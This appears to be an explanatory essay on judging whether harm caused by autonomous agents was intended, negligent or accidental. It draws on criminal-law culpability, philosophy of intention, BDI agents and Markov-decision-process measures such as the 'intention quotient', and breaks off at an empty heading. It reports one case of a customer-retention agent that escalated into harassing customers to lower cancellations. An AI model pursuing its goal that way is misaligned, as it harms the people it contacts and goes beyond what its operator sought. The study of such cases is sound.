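# Telling intended harm from negligence and accident in autonomous agents, and measuring evidence of intent

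## What has to be decided when an autonomous agent causes harm

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that selects its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, trading programs, and software assistants that send messages on a person's behalf. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, investigators have to decide between three explanations. The car's decisions may have been aimed at causing the collision. The people who built or ran the car may have failed to take reasonable care, for instance by letting it drive too fast past a crossing. Or the collision may have been an accident, neither intended nor caused by a lack of care. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction between intentional outcomes, negligent designs and actual accidents, and proposes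 a way to measure the evidence for intention.

The most familiar reason to ask whether a harm was intended, negligent or accidental is to assign blame. Courts attach different consequences to premeditated acts and to mistakes (Cano Córdoba, 2025, *Towards Responsible AI*), even when the injuries are the same. Engineers also need the answer because it affects what they should repair. If a car's decisions favour collisions, something is probably wrong with the objective it learned from, and a lower speed limit would not fix it. If the car merely drives too fast near schools, a lower limit may be enough. After a true accident, the car may not need fixing.

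Cano Córdoba and colleagues find it plausible that makers of agents that cause harm intentionally should face a higher liability standard than makers of agents that cause harm negligently or by accident. They assume this without arguing for it at length because, in their view, lawmakers had not yet worked out a liability scheme for autonomous agents.

### The agent and the people behind it

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. These facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were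 nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which is a question about care rather than intent.

Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to the company's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is some evidence that the car braked well, but much weaker evidence that it was driving cautiously, because the comparison puts the human in the car's situation, presumably already doing 17 mph past double-parked vehicles at drop-off time. A large part of NHTSA's task is to find out whether a careful driver would have been going that fast there.

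The investigation also covers how Waymo designed the system to behave around school zones and how the company handled the incident afterwards, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*. The investigators are therefore asking whether the car behaved carefully that morning and whether the people who designed and ran it took proper care.

The operator's intent and the agent's can differ. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a customer-retention agent whose operator wants fewer cancellations. The agent discovers that aggressive, guilt-laden follow-up messages lower the cancellation rate, and it escalates into harassment. The paper classes this as unintentional harm because it classifies harm by the operator's intent, and the operator never sought the harassment. For the agent, though, the harassment was the means to its goal. In the reverse case, a malicious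 operator deploys an agent to do damage. A well-meaning operator may also configure an agent badly or give it too much scope.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, compares an owner who intended the harm to anyone else who commits a crime with a tool. If the program learned the harmful behaviour without instruction from anyone, there may be no person who is criminally responsible. Ashton doubts that intent in the algorithm would prove intent in its owner, but thinks it might be useful evidence of what the owner had in mind. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and treats a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for the state of mind of its developer and deployer. In one of its examples, a system built to maximise user engagement at all costs foreseeably ends up generating harmful content, which might indicate some degree of carelessness in the people behind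 it rather than a specific intent. The retention agent shows why this inference needs caution, since its operator asked only for fewer cancellations. Cano Córdoba's method does not address who is responsible or who has to pay.

### The legal ladder

Criminal law has long graded harms by what the person who caused them had in mind. The tidiest version of this grading is in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute. Under its section on culpability, legislatures would replace older words that have no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four defined terms (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). The Code has no legal force itself, but it has been influential. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five US states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence, and New Hampshire has enacted the four terms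 in its criminal code (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*).

Section 2.02 of the Code lists states of mind from most to least culpable. The first is purpose. A person acts purposely towards a result when causing it is his "conscious object", as when a driver recognises an enemy on the crossing and steers at him. Purpose doesn't depend on the chance of success. Ashton borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If the shot kills, he still directly intended the death.

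Next comes knowledge. The person does not have the result as his object but is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. A driver late for a ferry pushes at speed through a crowd that fills the road. He would much rather the crowd were elsewhere, and he knows that he is going to hit someone. (English lawyers discuss roughly this state of mind under the name of oblique intent.)

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver is reckless if he sees people waiting at a crossing, thinks one of them may well step out, and keeps going at twice the speed limit to catch the next green light. A negligent person should have perceived the same sort of risk but didn't, like a driver who is reading a text message as he passes a school at drop-off time and never notices the children at the kerb.

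Both of the lower rungs in the Code require a "gross deviation" from proper conduct. This is a higher bar than in everyday speech and most civil claims for damages, where negligence just means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. If a driver is watching the road and keeping to a sensible speed when she hits a child who darts out from behind a van, the harm is an accident and falls on none of the rungs.

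The levels differ in what an investigator has to examine. Purpose and knowledge depend only on the driver's state of mind. Recklessness requires that the driver was actually aware of the risk, but whether the risk was acceptable is judged against how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. Negligence rests mainly on that outside standard, because the fault is the driver's failure to notice the risk. Even then, the Code takes into account the circumstances known to the driver, so his state of mind still matters.

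English law once used an objective standard for intention too. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a person intended a result if a reasonable person would have foreseen it as the natural consequence of the action. Ashton writes that this position was soon reversed because it brought intention too close to gross negligence and blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Inferring an autonomous agent's aims from the foreseeability of a harm could lead to the same confusion.

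A more culpable state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If an offence requires recklessness, for example, purpose or knowledge is also enough, so a driver cannot escape a charge of recklessness by proving that he acted deliberately. A prosecutor need only prove the state of mind that the offence requires. Under section 2.05, some offences require no proof of any state of mind.

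Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence and accident don't fit neatly into three verdicts of intended harm, negligence and accident. Intended harm clearly covers purpose and, on some accounts, knowledge. Recklessness has no verdict of its own, since a reckless driver is aware of the danger but doesn't aim to cause a collision. If an investigator classifies the case as negligence, the record omits the driver's awareness of the danger.

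A more basic difficulty is that the Code's definitions depend on what a person is conscious or aware of, which courts have to infer even with human defendants. Ashton quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, who told the jury that since they could not open a man's head and look inside, they had to decide on what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. Ashton thinks algorithms might be easier to judge, because an examiner with access can look inside them. But he also notes that agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error without an internal model of the world, may never explicitly predict what their actions will lead to, so an examiner might find no prediction inside them. The examiner could still use the agent's behaviour as evidence, but weighing it requires a description of the agent's situations and choices that is exact enough to calculate with.

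### States, actions and policies

Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe the agent and its environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* is one way the world can be at a given moment, and it includes all the information the agent has for deciding what to do, such as the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position and the condition of the road. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as braking. For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each state that could come next. On an icy road, braking might lower the car's speed seven times in ten and leave it unchanged the other three. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the modeller has to include in the state anything else about the past that matters.

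A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It covers every state in the model, including ones the agent never visits, so it determines what the car would do on any drive. Policies can involve memory or chance, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues use only the simplest kind, with one fixed action per state. A *trace* is the sequence of states that the agent passed through, or could have passed through, on one drive.

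These pieces determine the *reachability probability*, the chance that an agent starting in a given state and following a given policy will eventually enter one of a chosen set of states. In a crash inquiry, the chosen set contains every state that counts as a collision. To calculate the probability by hand, one multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each trace that ends in a collision and adds the results. Larger models need software called a probabilistic model checker. The traffic model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues has about 120,000 states, even with only one car and one pedestrian.

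All such figures describe the model, and they apply to the real road only as far as the model resembles it. Cano Córdoba gives the same caveat for his own results. If the modeller misjudged the ice, the software will compute exact figures for a road that differs from the real one.

### Four drivers at a crossing

The following model has two decisions and fictional numbers, and is small enough to work through on paper. In state s1, a car is approaching a crossing and can go fast or slow. Going fast leads with probability 0.8 to state s2, where the car is near the crossing and a pedestrian is in the road. Going slow leads to s2 with probability 0.2, because the pedestrian has usually cleared the road by then. Otherwise the road is safe and the scenario ends. In s2, the car can accelerate, which leads to a collision with probability 0.9, or brake, which leads to one with probability 0.1. If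 there is no collision, the pedestrian crosses unhurt.

Two possible actions in each of two states make four policies, or four drivers.

| Driver | Action in s1 | Action in s2 | Probability of reaching s2 | Probability of collision once in s2 | Probability of collision from s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fast | accelerate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| B | fast | brake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| C | slow | accelerate | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
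| D | slow | brake | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Only one trace ends in a collision (s1, then s2, then collision), so the last column is the product of the two before it. In a thousand approaches, driver A would reach s2 about 800 times and hit the pedestrian about 720 times. Driver D would reach s2 about 200 times and hit the pedestrian about 20 times. The second decision affects the risk more than the first, because braking instead of accelerating divides the risk by nine, while approaching slowly instead of fast divides it by four. This is why B, who arrives fast, has fewer than half as many collisions as C.

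An investigator who considers only what happens from s2 onward will find no difference between B and D, because both brake and both then have a one in ten chance of a collision. B's fault, if it is one, is in the approach, where B is four times as likely as D to meet the pedestrian. The Santa Monica case has the same structure, since Waymo's comparison concerns the braking, while NHTSA's question also covers the approach.

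All four drivers can also leave the same trace. D does so once in fifty approaches, and a record of only the states would then look exactly like A's. A log of the actions would distinguish D from A after a crash, but it is less useful after a drive without one. If C and D both approach slowly and find the road safe, their logs are identical and don't show that C would have accelerated at the pedestrian.

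Software drives many cars at once, so D's 0.02 chance of a collision on each approach is less careful than it may look. Ashton warns that in automation a tiny chance of a bad outcome grows with repetition. Over a hundred independent approaches, D's policy has an 87 per cent chance of at least one collision. The level of risk that counts as unreasonable also depends on how serious the harm is. Ashton observes that a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is not the same as a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone.

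A's 0.72 does not settle whether A intended the harm either. A driver who wanted to hit the pedestrian would go fast and accelerate, but so might a driver who only wanted to get to work and paid no attention to the crossing. The figure is more informative when compared with what other drivers could have achieved from the same position. Cano Córdoba and colleagues base their two proposed measures, the scope of agency and the intention quotient, on that comparison.

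## Choosing an account of intention that can apply to a machine

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, even in people, and most of their theories involve beliefs, wants or self-knowledge that a car may not have. Anyone who wants to know whether driver A meant to hit the pedestrian has to pick a theory before measuring anything, because what counts as evidence depends on the theory.

### Three uses of the word

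The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three ordinary uses of the word. People intend to do things in the future, they do one thing with the intention of achieving another, and they do things intentionally. At the crossing, driver A accelerates intentionally if pressing the pedal was not a slip. A could be accelerating with the intention of hitting the pedestrian or of getting to work. If A decided in s1 to accelerate at anyone in the road, A had an intention for the future before anyone was there.

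A harm inquiry is mostly about the intention with which somebody acted. Nearly every driver presses the pedal intentionally, including those who never see the pedestrian, so an intentional action is not enough to show intended harm. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the intention with which an AI system acts, and distinguishes it from intentional action and from intentions for the future.

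A single act can fit one of these uses of "intention" and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man hired to pump water into a house who keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. On its account, he poisons the household intentionally, although he never intended to harm anyone.

A machine that has stopped learning may always have intentions for the future. Ashton suggests that an algorithm with a fixed policy arguably already has a commitment to act in a particular way. Driver C's policy is to accelerate in s2, and it has this policy even on drives where the road turns out to be clear. If accelerating in s2 would count as intended harm, C has that intention throughout every uneventful drive. Ashton notes that, under the English law of attempts, a program could therefore be committing a crime from the day its owner switches it on. He compares this result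 to the film *Minority Report* and expects it to cause unforeseen problems.

### What Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman would require of a car

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, quotes her explanation of that sense: a positive answer "gives a reason for acting". "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a "why" question, but it gives a cause. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary. It still applies if the person answers "For no particular reason", so idle behaviour can be intentional.

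Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves. To explain this knowledge, she imagined a man buying groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if either man's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

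This example carries over to machines. Suppose engineers find a variable in a car's software that tracks a collision two seconds ahead. It could be a forecast, like the detective's list, or a target, like the shopper's. The engineers can find out by creating a mismatch between the variable and the road in a simulator. The variable was a forecast if the software revises it to fit the road, and a target if the car steers to bring about what the variable represents.

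The question "Why?" applies less well to machines. Most driving software can't answer it, and although a language model nearly always can, and fluently, it may put its answer together afterwards from the record of what it did, as a detective would. Anscombe questions whether even a person's statement of his intentions can settle what they were. But she also discusses intention in animals, which can't answer either, so being unable to answer doesn't by itself rule out intention in a machine.

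Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963) that reasons are causes. On his view, a person acts for a reason when he has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, believes that his action is of that kind, and acts because of both. The causal condition is needed because someone can have a reason for doing something and do it without acting for that reason. Suppose a driver recognises a man he hates on a crossing, but accelerates only because he is late, and hits him. The driver had a reason to hit the man, but his hatred did not cause him to accelerate.

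For a machine, Davidson's view requires one internal state that works like a preference, another that works like a prediction, and evidence that the two together caused the action. With enough access, engineers could alter the preference and see whether the car still accelerates.

Even when an intention causes the intended action, the action may not be intentional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, the intention makes him nervous, and the nerves make him shake. His intention caused the shaking, but he didn't shake intentionally. Similarly, a self-driving car's planner might select ramming a pedestrian as a goal, which overloads the processor. The brakes then respond late, and the car rolls into him before it starts to carry out the plan. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can give a general account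 of how an intention must cause an action for the action to be intentional.

Davidson's early theory could not account for a person who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. He later accepted such cases and identified intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Michael Bratman objected that people can choose between options they know to be equally good. A car that picks at random between two routes with the same score would raise the same difficulty.

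Bratman's own theory, published in 1987, treats intentions as parts of plans. An intention differs from even a very strong desire because it involves a commitment. The person keeps it without constantly reopening the question, and reasons from it about what else to do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the effect as a filter that keeps an agent from reconsidering every possible action at every moment. Someone who intends to drive to the airport on Friday stops considering invitations to Friday lunch and starts thinking about petrol. Bratman also thinks that intentions should be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, and that anyone who intends an end should intend the means he believes necessary for it. He originally defended these requirements on practical grounds, since people who meet them are better at coordinating with others and with their own future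 selves.

On Bratman's account, a machine would need a stored plan that persists, narrows its options and survives small changes in circumstances. None of the four drivers has such a plan. Driver A accelerates in s2 because its policy pairs s2 with "accelerate", and it would do the same if it had reached s2 by accident. A software assistant that writes itself a to-do list and keeps working through it looks much closer to what Bratman describes.

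The planning theory has its own weakness in explaining fast, unplanned actions. Bratman allows that some spontaneous acts may be intentional without any intention behind them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why intentional action should involve intentions at all if intentions are plans. This problem could easily arise in a crash inquiry, because a car may swerve at someone within a fraction of a second.

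### Intentions written into a program

AI researchers soon used Bratman's theory as a kind of software specification. In "Intention is choice with commitment" (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a logic that defines intention using the simpler notions of beliefs, goals, and the start and completion of actions. An agent is committed to a goal if it keeps the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Roughly, it intends to do something if it is committed to having done it. In Ashton's summary of the definition, an agent that intends a state of affairs must also have at least an initial plan, and events on the way there must not depart from its goals.

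The condition about events on the way to the outcome is meant to exclude lucky accidents. Ward and colleagues retell a well-known case in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it by running anyone over.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI, in the 1990s. A typical BDI program stores its beliefs, goals and current intentions separately, and the programmer supplies a library of plans. On each cycle the program updates its beliefs from its sensors, looks for plans that suit its goals, adds a chosen plan to its intentions and carries out the next step. The program drops an intention once it has achieved it or its stored beliefs imply that it can't.

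An investigator could stop such a car just before impact and print out its intentions. If the printout contained "reach the depot by nine" and no plan involving the pedestrian, that would be good evidence that the collision wasn't an aim. Lagioia and Sartor (2020), whose work Ashton reviews, conclude that an AI system built in this way can have the mental element of a crime. The investigator would still need to check the steps under each intention, because programmers choose the labels and an intention called "avoid pedestrian" could contain steps that steer the car at a pedestrian. Ashton also notes that Bratman's theory and the symbolic AI of the 1980s may have influenced each other, in which case a legal test taken from Bratman already contains some assumptions about how software works.

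Learned policies have no such list. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its actions earn more reward, and nobody writes or names a plan. Engineers might extract driver A's whole policy from a trained network and find "accelerate" next to s2, but nothing that explains it. The policy could have come from a reward for collisions or from a reward for short journeys that took no account of pedestrians. Ward and colleagues reject BDI frameworks for assessing machine-learning systems because these frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and are hard to combine with statistical learning.

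Combining BDI ideas with Markov decision processes does not remove the difficulty. In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues write beliefs as formulas about the environment and intentions as formulas about the paths through it. A belief and an intention *cohere* if, in some environment that fits the belief, some policy achieves the intention with a probability above a chosen threshold. Their example is Theo, who has five dollars and wants both to attend a five-dollar concert and to buy a five-dollar drink. He can do both only if a free ticket arrives in the post, which he thinks has at most a one per cent chance of happening. The combined intention coheres with his beliefs at a threshold of zero but not at 0.05, although each intention alone would cohere at 0.05.

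In the same calculation for the crossing, the policy most likely to cause a collision succeeds with probability 0.72 (driver A), and the policy most likely to avoid one succeeds with probability 0.98 (driver D). Both probabilities exceed a threshold of 0.5, so an intention to collide and an intention to avoid colliding both cohere with the same beliefs about the road. The logic can therefore be used to check a stated intention, but not to work out which intention a driver has. A threshold also conflicts with the law in the case of the assassin who fires from too far away, because the law counts the death as intended however small his chance of success was.

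Some researchers instead look for goals inside trained models. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that read out sub-goals from language models and intervened on the models. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the readouts or the resulting text agreed with a target sub-goal, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. The interventions are more useful to an investigator than the readouts because they give evidence about whether the encoded goal affects what the model does. But the method relies on having a target sub-goal for comparison, which someone investigating a crash usually lacks.

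### Dennett's stance and the dispute over machines

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to talk about a machine's intentions without examining its internals. An observer could predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its design, but it is usually far easier to ask what a player who wanted to win would do in that position. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, and then predicts that it will act rationally. If these predictions are reliable across many situations, then on Dennett's view the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further inner fact to discover.

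Critics reply that this only gives useful predictions a new name. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, but an engineer learns nothing from this that they couldn't learn from the wiring diagram. The objection has some force in the crossing example, where a wish to hit the pedestrian and a wish to get to work predict driver A's actions equally well.

A defender of Dennett can answer that the two descriptions lead to different predictions in other situations. If the pedestrian were standing on the pavement, a driver who wanted to hit her would leave the road to do it, and a driver in a hurry would not. This is a fair reply, but it means that attributing intent requires tests beyond the crash itself.

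Language models have sharpened the dispute because they produce statements about their own beliefs and plans. Ward and colleagues report that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan advises against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". Some researchers avoid these words. Carroll and colleagues write that a manipulative system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and Pacchiardi and colleagues define lying by language models without mentioning intent. Ward and colleagues object that "as if" is imprecise. They prefer to keep the word "intend" and test for it in behaviour by asking, roughly, whether another action would have suited the agent just as well if it had guaranteed the same outcome.

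Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, go further and leave out mental states. They want to recognise intention from observable data alone, using measures from information theory, and they treat intention as a matter of degree, as criminal courts do when they grade culpability. They cite Martela (2025) as one of the philosophers who have recently raised the problem of recognising intentions in non-human agents, in his case generative agents and AI-controlled drones.

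*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency in AI systems of the kind people attribute to them. Part of its argument concerns *intentionality* in the philosophical sense of being about something, which is different from having a purpose. Grindrod argues that language models produce words by using a mapping between their internal states and the outside world, so their words do refer to things. The paper replies that even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the models perform this mapping intentionally. This reply seems right, since a map can be about the Alps without intending anything. But it does not address the narrower claim that a system's choices can depend on an outcome in the way that a purposeful agent's would.

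Ashton gives a more general reason for taking machine intent seriously, which is that humans are not alone in having intent. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food and can plan to use a tool later. Courts convict companies of crimes, although Ashton concedes that companies are made up of people with their own intentions. These comparisons make it hard to insist that intent requires a human brain, but they are weak evidence about whether any particular program has intent.

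The dispute matters more to courts than to engineers. If a car's choices depended on the collision, engineers can repair it without settling what to call that dependence. Meeting a definition based on behaviour cannot show that the car had the "conscious object" described in the Model Penal Code.

### Ashton's requirements

Ashton drew up twelve requirements for a definition of intent that suits algorithms, mostly from criminal law.

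| Requirement | What a definition has to respect |
|---|---|
| Awareness | The agent was aware of the result, or could have been. |
| Freedom of choice | The agent had another action available. |
| Performance | The agent has acted. Someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket does not yet intend to win. |
| Causal link | The agent's action causes the result. A football fan can't intend a win without believing that he can affect it. |
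| Knowledge of causal effect | The agent foresaw the result, which rules out freak outcomes. |
| Foreseeable, not likely | A directly intended result can be improbable. |
| Means-end consistency | An agent that intends an end also intends the intermediate results it needs. |
| Side effects | An extremely likely side effect can count as obliquely intended. |
| Commitment | An agent intends a future result only if it is committed to the action that would cause it. |
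| Subjective judgement | Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own view of the world. |
| Temporal consistency | The intention existed when the agent acted. |
| Independence from success | A failed attempt can be just as intentional as a successful one. |

Anscombe's theory accounts well for awareness and foresight, because under it an act is not intentional if the agent did not know they were doing it. It also accounts for acts done as means to an end. If the man at the pump intends to kill, he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. Anscombe treats each later step as an intention with which he does the one before it.

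Davidson's theory takes account of subjective judgement because it includes the agent's belief about what the action will do. It also allows an agent to intend an unlikely result, but not one the agent believes impossible. Only Davidson's later version allows for commitment to a future act. Bratman's theory and Cohen and Levesque's logic are strongest on commitment. Ashton identifies his own means-end requirement with one of Bratman's principles.

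Side effects are a problem for all these theories, since none of them counts a result as intended just because the person foresaw it as virtually certain. Ashton acknowledges that other disciplines don't share the law's view that such results are intended, and he covers side effects in a separate definition.

Dennett's stance is especially hard to apply when intent has to be judged by what the agent actually believed. The observer credits a car with the beliefs it ought to have, which is close to the reasoning in *DPP v Smith*, where the court took the defendant to intend whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. If the car's sensors missed the pedestrian, the observer needs to know that before saying what the car was trying to do.

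Two of Ashton's requirements seem to conflict. Under "performance", a person with a firm plan to buy a lottery ticket tomorrow doesn't yet intend to win, but under "commitment" he apparently could intend to already. Ashton handles this with another definition, *ulterior intent*, for acts still to come. The conflict hardly matters after a crash, when the car has already acted, but it would matter to a regulator inspecting a policy before deployment.

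According to Ashton, an agent also needs certain capacities before the requirements apply to it, including plans, some preference about the state of the world, and a causal model with which it can predict the results of its actions. A program that picks its actions at random would not qualify, and in his view neither would a reinforcement-learning agent early in training, which tries actions to find out what they do. So a warehouse robot that knocks over a shelf while exploring hasn't intended the damage, although whoever let it explore near the shelves may have been careless. Ashton does credit trained model-free agents with a kind of implicit planning, because the rewards they learned from carry information about later states, even though the agents may never look more than a step ahead.

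### When only behaviour is visible

Investigators with full access can choose a theory of intention that suits the machine. For a BDI program, they can read the intentions. For a planner that predicts outcomes and scores them, they can look for Davidson's pair of causes. For an assistant that keeps a written plan, they can check whether it sticks to the plan when circumstances change. Often, though, the manufacturer won't give access to the software, or nobody can interpret it, so investigators can't directly examine self-knowledge, causes or commitments. They can still find out what the agent could have done, how likely each option was to cause the harm, and which option it took, both during the incident and in similar situations.

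Cano Córdoba builds his method on such facts. He is inspired mostly by Bratman's planning theory but does not model beliefs or states of mind. His definition of intention starts from an existing analogy between BDI agents that act optimally and agents in a Markov decision process, and it assumes the agent has perfect information.

Ashton's definition of direct intent can also be applied without evidence of the agent's internal workings. It normally requires that the agent aimed at the result. If the aim is unclear, it is enough that the agent foresaw that its action could cause the result and had an alternative that it foresaw was less likely to do so. Ashton calls this an *implicit aim* and argues that courts already reason in this way. If a man of sound mind points a gun that he knows is loaded at someone's head and fires, people can conclude that he meant harm without direct evidence of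 his thoughts.

Under the implicit aim, too many drivers at the crossing count as directly intending a collision. Driver B arrives fast and brakes, with a 0.08 chance of a collision, but could have arrived slowly and braked, with a chance of 0.02. If B foresaw this, the test implies that B directly intended the collision, even though B braked as soon as the pedestrian was in the road. Ashton recognises the problem, remarking that a very safe car might never leave the garage and that the test needs balancing against the agent's overall task. But his clause depends only on whether a less dangerous option existed, so B meets it at 0.08 just as A does at 0.72.

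## Computing how strongly a policy favours an event

A graded measure can distinguish driver A from driver B, which Ashton's implicit aim cannot. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare the probability of the event under the agent's policy with the highest and lowest probabilities possible under any policy, and calculate where it falls between them. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis keeps this comparison but changes several related definitions.

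### An agent that does everything it can

The simplest version assumes the agent knows its environment perfectly and its makers built it optimally. Such an agent intends an event if, from every state, its policy makes the event as likely as any policy could. At the crossing, only driver A meets this test, with the highest possible collision probability from both s1 (0.72) and s2 (0.9). Cano Córdoba also applies the test to single states. Driver C passes it in s2, where it accelerates, but not in s1, where its collision probability of 0.18 is far below the maximum.

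This definition is too generous when nothing the driver does can change the outcome, because every policy then reaches the maximum and even careful driver D would show evidence of intending the collision. It is also too strict, since a car that reached 0.71 instead of 0.72 would fail. In the 2023 paper, Cano Córdoba and colleagues counted any shortfall as evidence of non-intentional behaviour, but the thesis drops that clause.

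Cano Córdoba gives three reasons why an agent that intends an event might still fall short of the maximum. Its developers may have stopped training it too early. They may have trained it for several conflicting goals. Or they may have trained it in a model of the world that differs from the one investigators later use to judge it.

Any of these could produce driver C. Agents that learn by trial and error often learn what to do close to a reward before they learn how to get there, so a half-trained agent rewarded for collisions might accelerate in s2 but still approach slowly. A fully trained agent might approach slowly because its developers also rewarded it for saving fuel. If the pedestrians in the training simulator crossed slowly, a slow approach may have been the best way to encounter one.

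Sometimes the two models differ only in detail. A car may learn to drive in a simulator where speed varies continuously, while the investigators' model rounds speed to whole metres per second. Cano Córdoba expects such simplification to preserve the agent's overall behaviour but lose some details. He therefore wants a measure that still detects when a policy is close to the maximum.

### Agency and the intention quotient

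For any state, let P_max be the highest probability of the event that any of the policies under comparison could give from there, and P_min the lowest. P_agent is the probability under the agent's own policy. The two measures are:

Agency = P_max − P_min

Intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency is 1 if the agent could either guarantee the event or rule it out, and close to 0 if its choices hardly change the event's probability. The quotient is 0 for a policy that makes the event as unlikely as possible and 1 for a policy that makes it as likely as possible. The last four columns of this table give the quotients of the four drivers.

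| State | P_min | P_max | Agency | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For example, B's collision probability from s1 is 0.08, so its quotient there is (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.70, or about 0.09. This means that B's policy adds about 9 per cent of the risk that a policy could add to the unavoidable minimum, not that there is a 9 per cent chance that B intended to hit somebody.

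Cano Córdoba treats the quotient as the amount of evidence and agency as the confidence an investigator can have in it. If ice in front of the crossing makes the chance of a collision 0.90 when the car accelerates and 0.89 when it brakes, a driver who accelerates gets a quotient of 1. But the agency is only 0.01, so the investigator can have little confidence in that evidence. The difference of one percentage point is probably smaller than the error in the modeller's estimate of the ice.

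Agency in s1 compares whole policies, so it includes the later decision in s2 as well as the choice between fast and slow. If the car could only go slow in s1, agency there would still be 0.16, because the driver could accelerate or brake later.

Agency also depends on where the scenario ends. It is 0.70 over a single approach but only about 0.13 at the start of a hundred approaches, because even D then has an 87 per cent chance of at least one collision and A is practically certain to have one. The drivers are the same in both cases, but nearly any policy leads to a collision over a long enough period. Cano Córdoba sets no time limit on reaching the event, which works at the crossing only because the model stops after one approach.

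### Averaging over a trace

A crash inquiry usually covers a series of states, called a trace. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute the agency of a trace as the plain average of the agency in its states. For the quotient, they use an average weighted by each state's agency. The driver's behaviour therefore counts more in states where it had a lot of influence than on the ice, where it had little.

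The weighted average has a simpler form. Multiplying a state's quotient by its agency cancels the denominator and leaves P_agent − P_min. So the quotient of a trace is:

Sum of (P_agent − P_min) / Sum of (P_max − P_min)

For driver C, the differences in the numerator are 0.16 in s1 and 0.80 in s2, and the agencies in the denominator are 0.70 and 0.80. Summing each over the two states and dividing gives 0.96 / 1.50, or 0.64. The same calculation gives 1 for A, 0.04 for B and 0 for D, so B now scores almost as low as D.

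The trace in a crash inquiry also contains the collision itself, since Cano Córdoba defines the trace under study as one that ends in the event. Once the car has hit the pedestrian, the probability of a collision is 1 under every policy, so agency is 0 and the quotient is 0/0, which is undefined. The simpler form avoids this problem because the collision state adds nothing to either sum. But including that state still lowers average agency from 1.50 / 2 = 0.75 to 1.50 / 3 = 0.50, because the average divides by the number of states.

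A more serious weakness is that the quotient depends on how finely the modeller divides time. Suppose the approach takes forty steps instead of one, and the driver has nothing to decide until the last. Each extra state has the same probabilities as s1, because the same decisions lie ahead. C's quotient falls from 0.64 to (40 × 0.16 + 0.80) / (40 × 0.70 + 0.80) = 0.25, although C does nothing differently. At ten steps a second, the forty steps cover four seconds of driving.

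### Thresholds and verdicts

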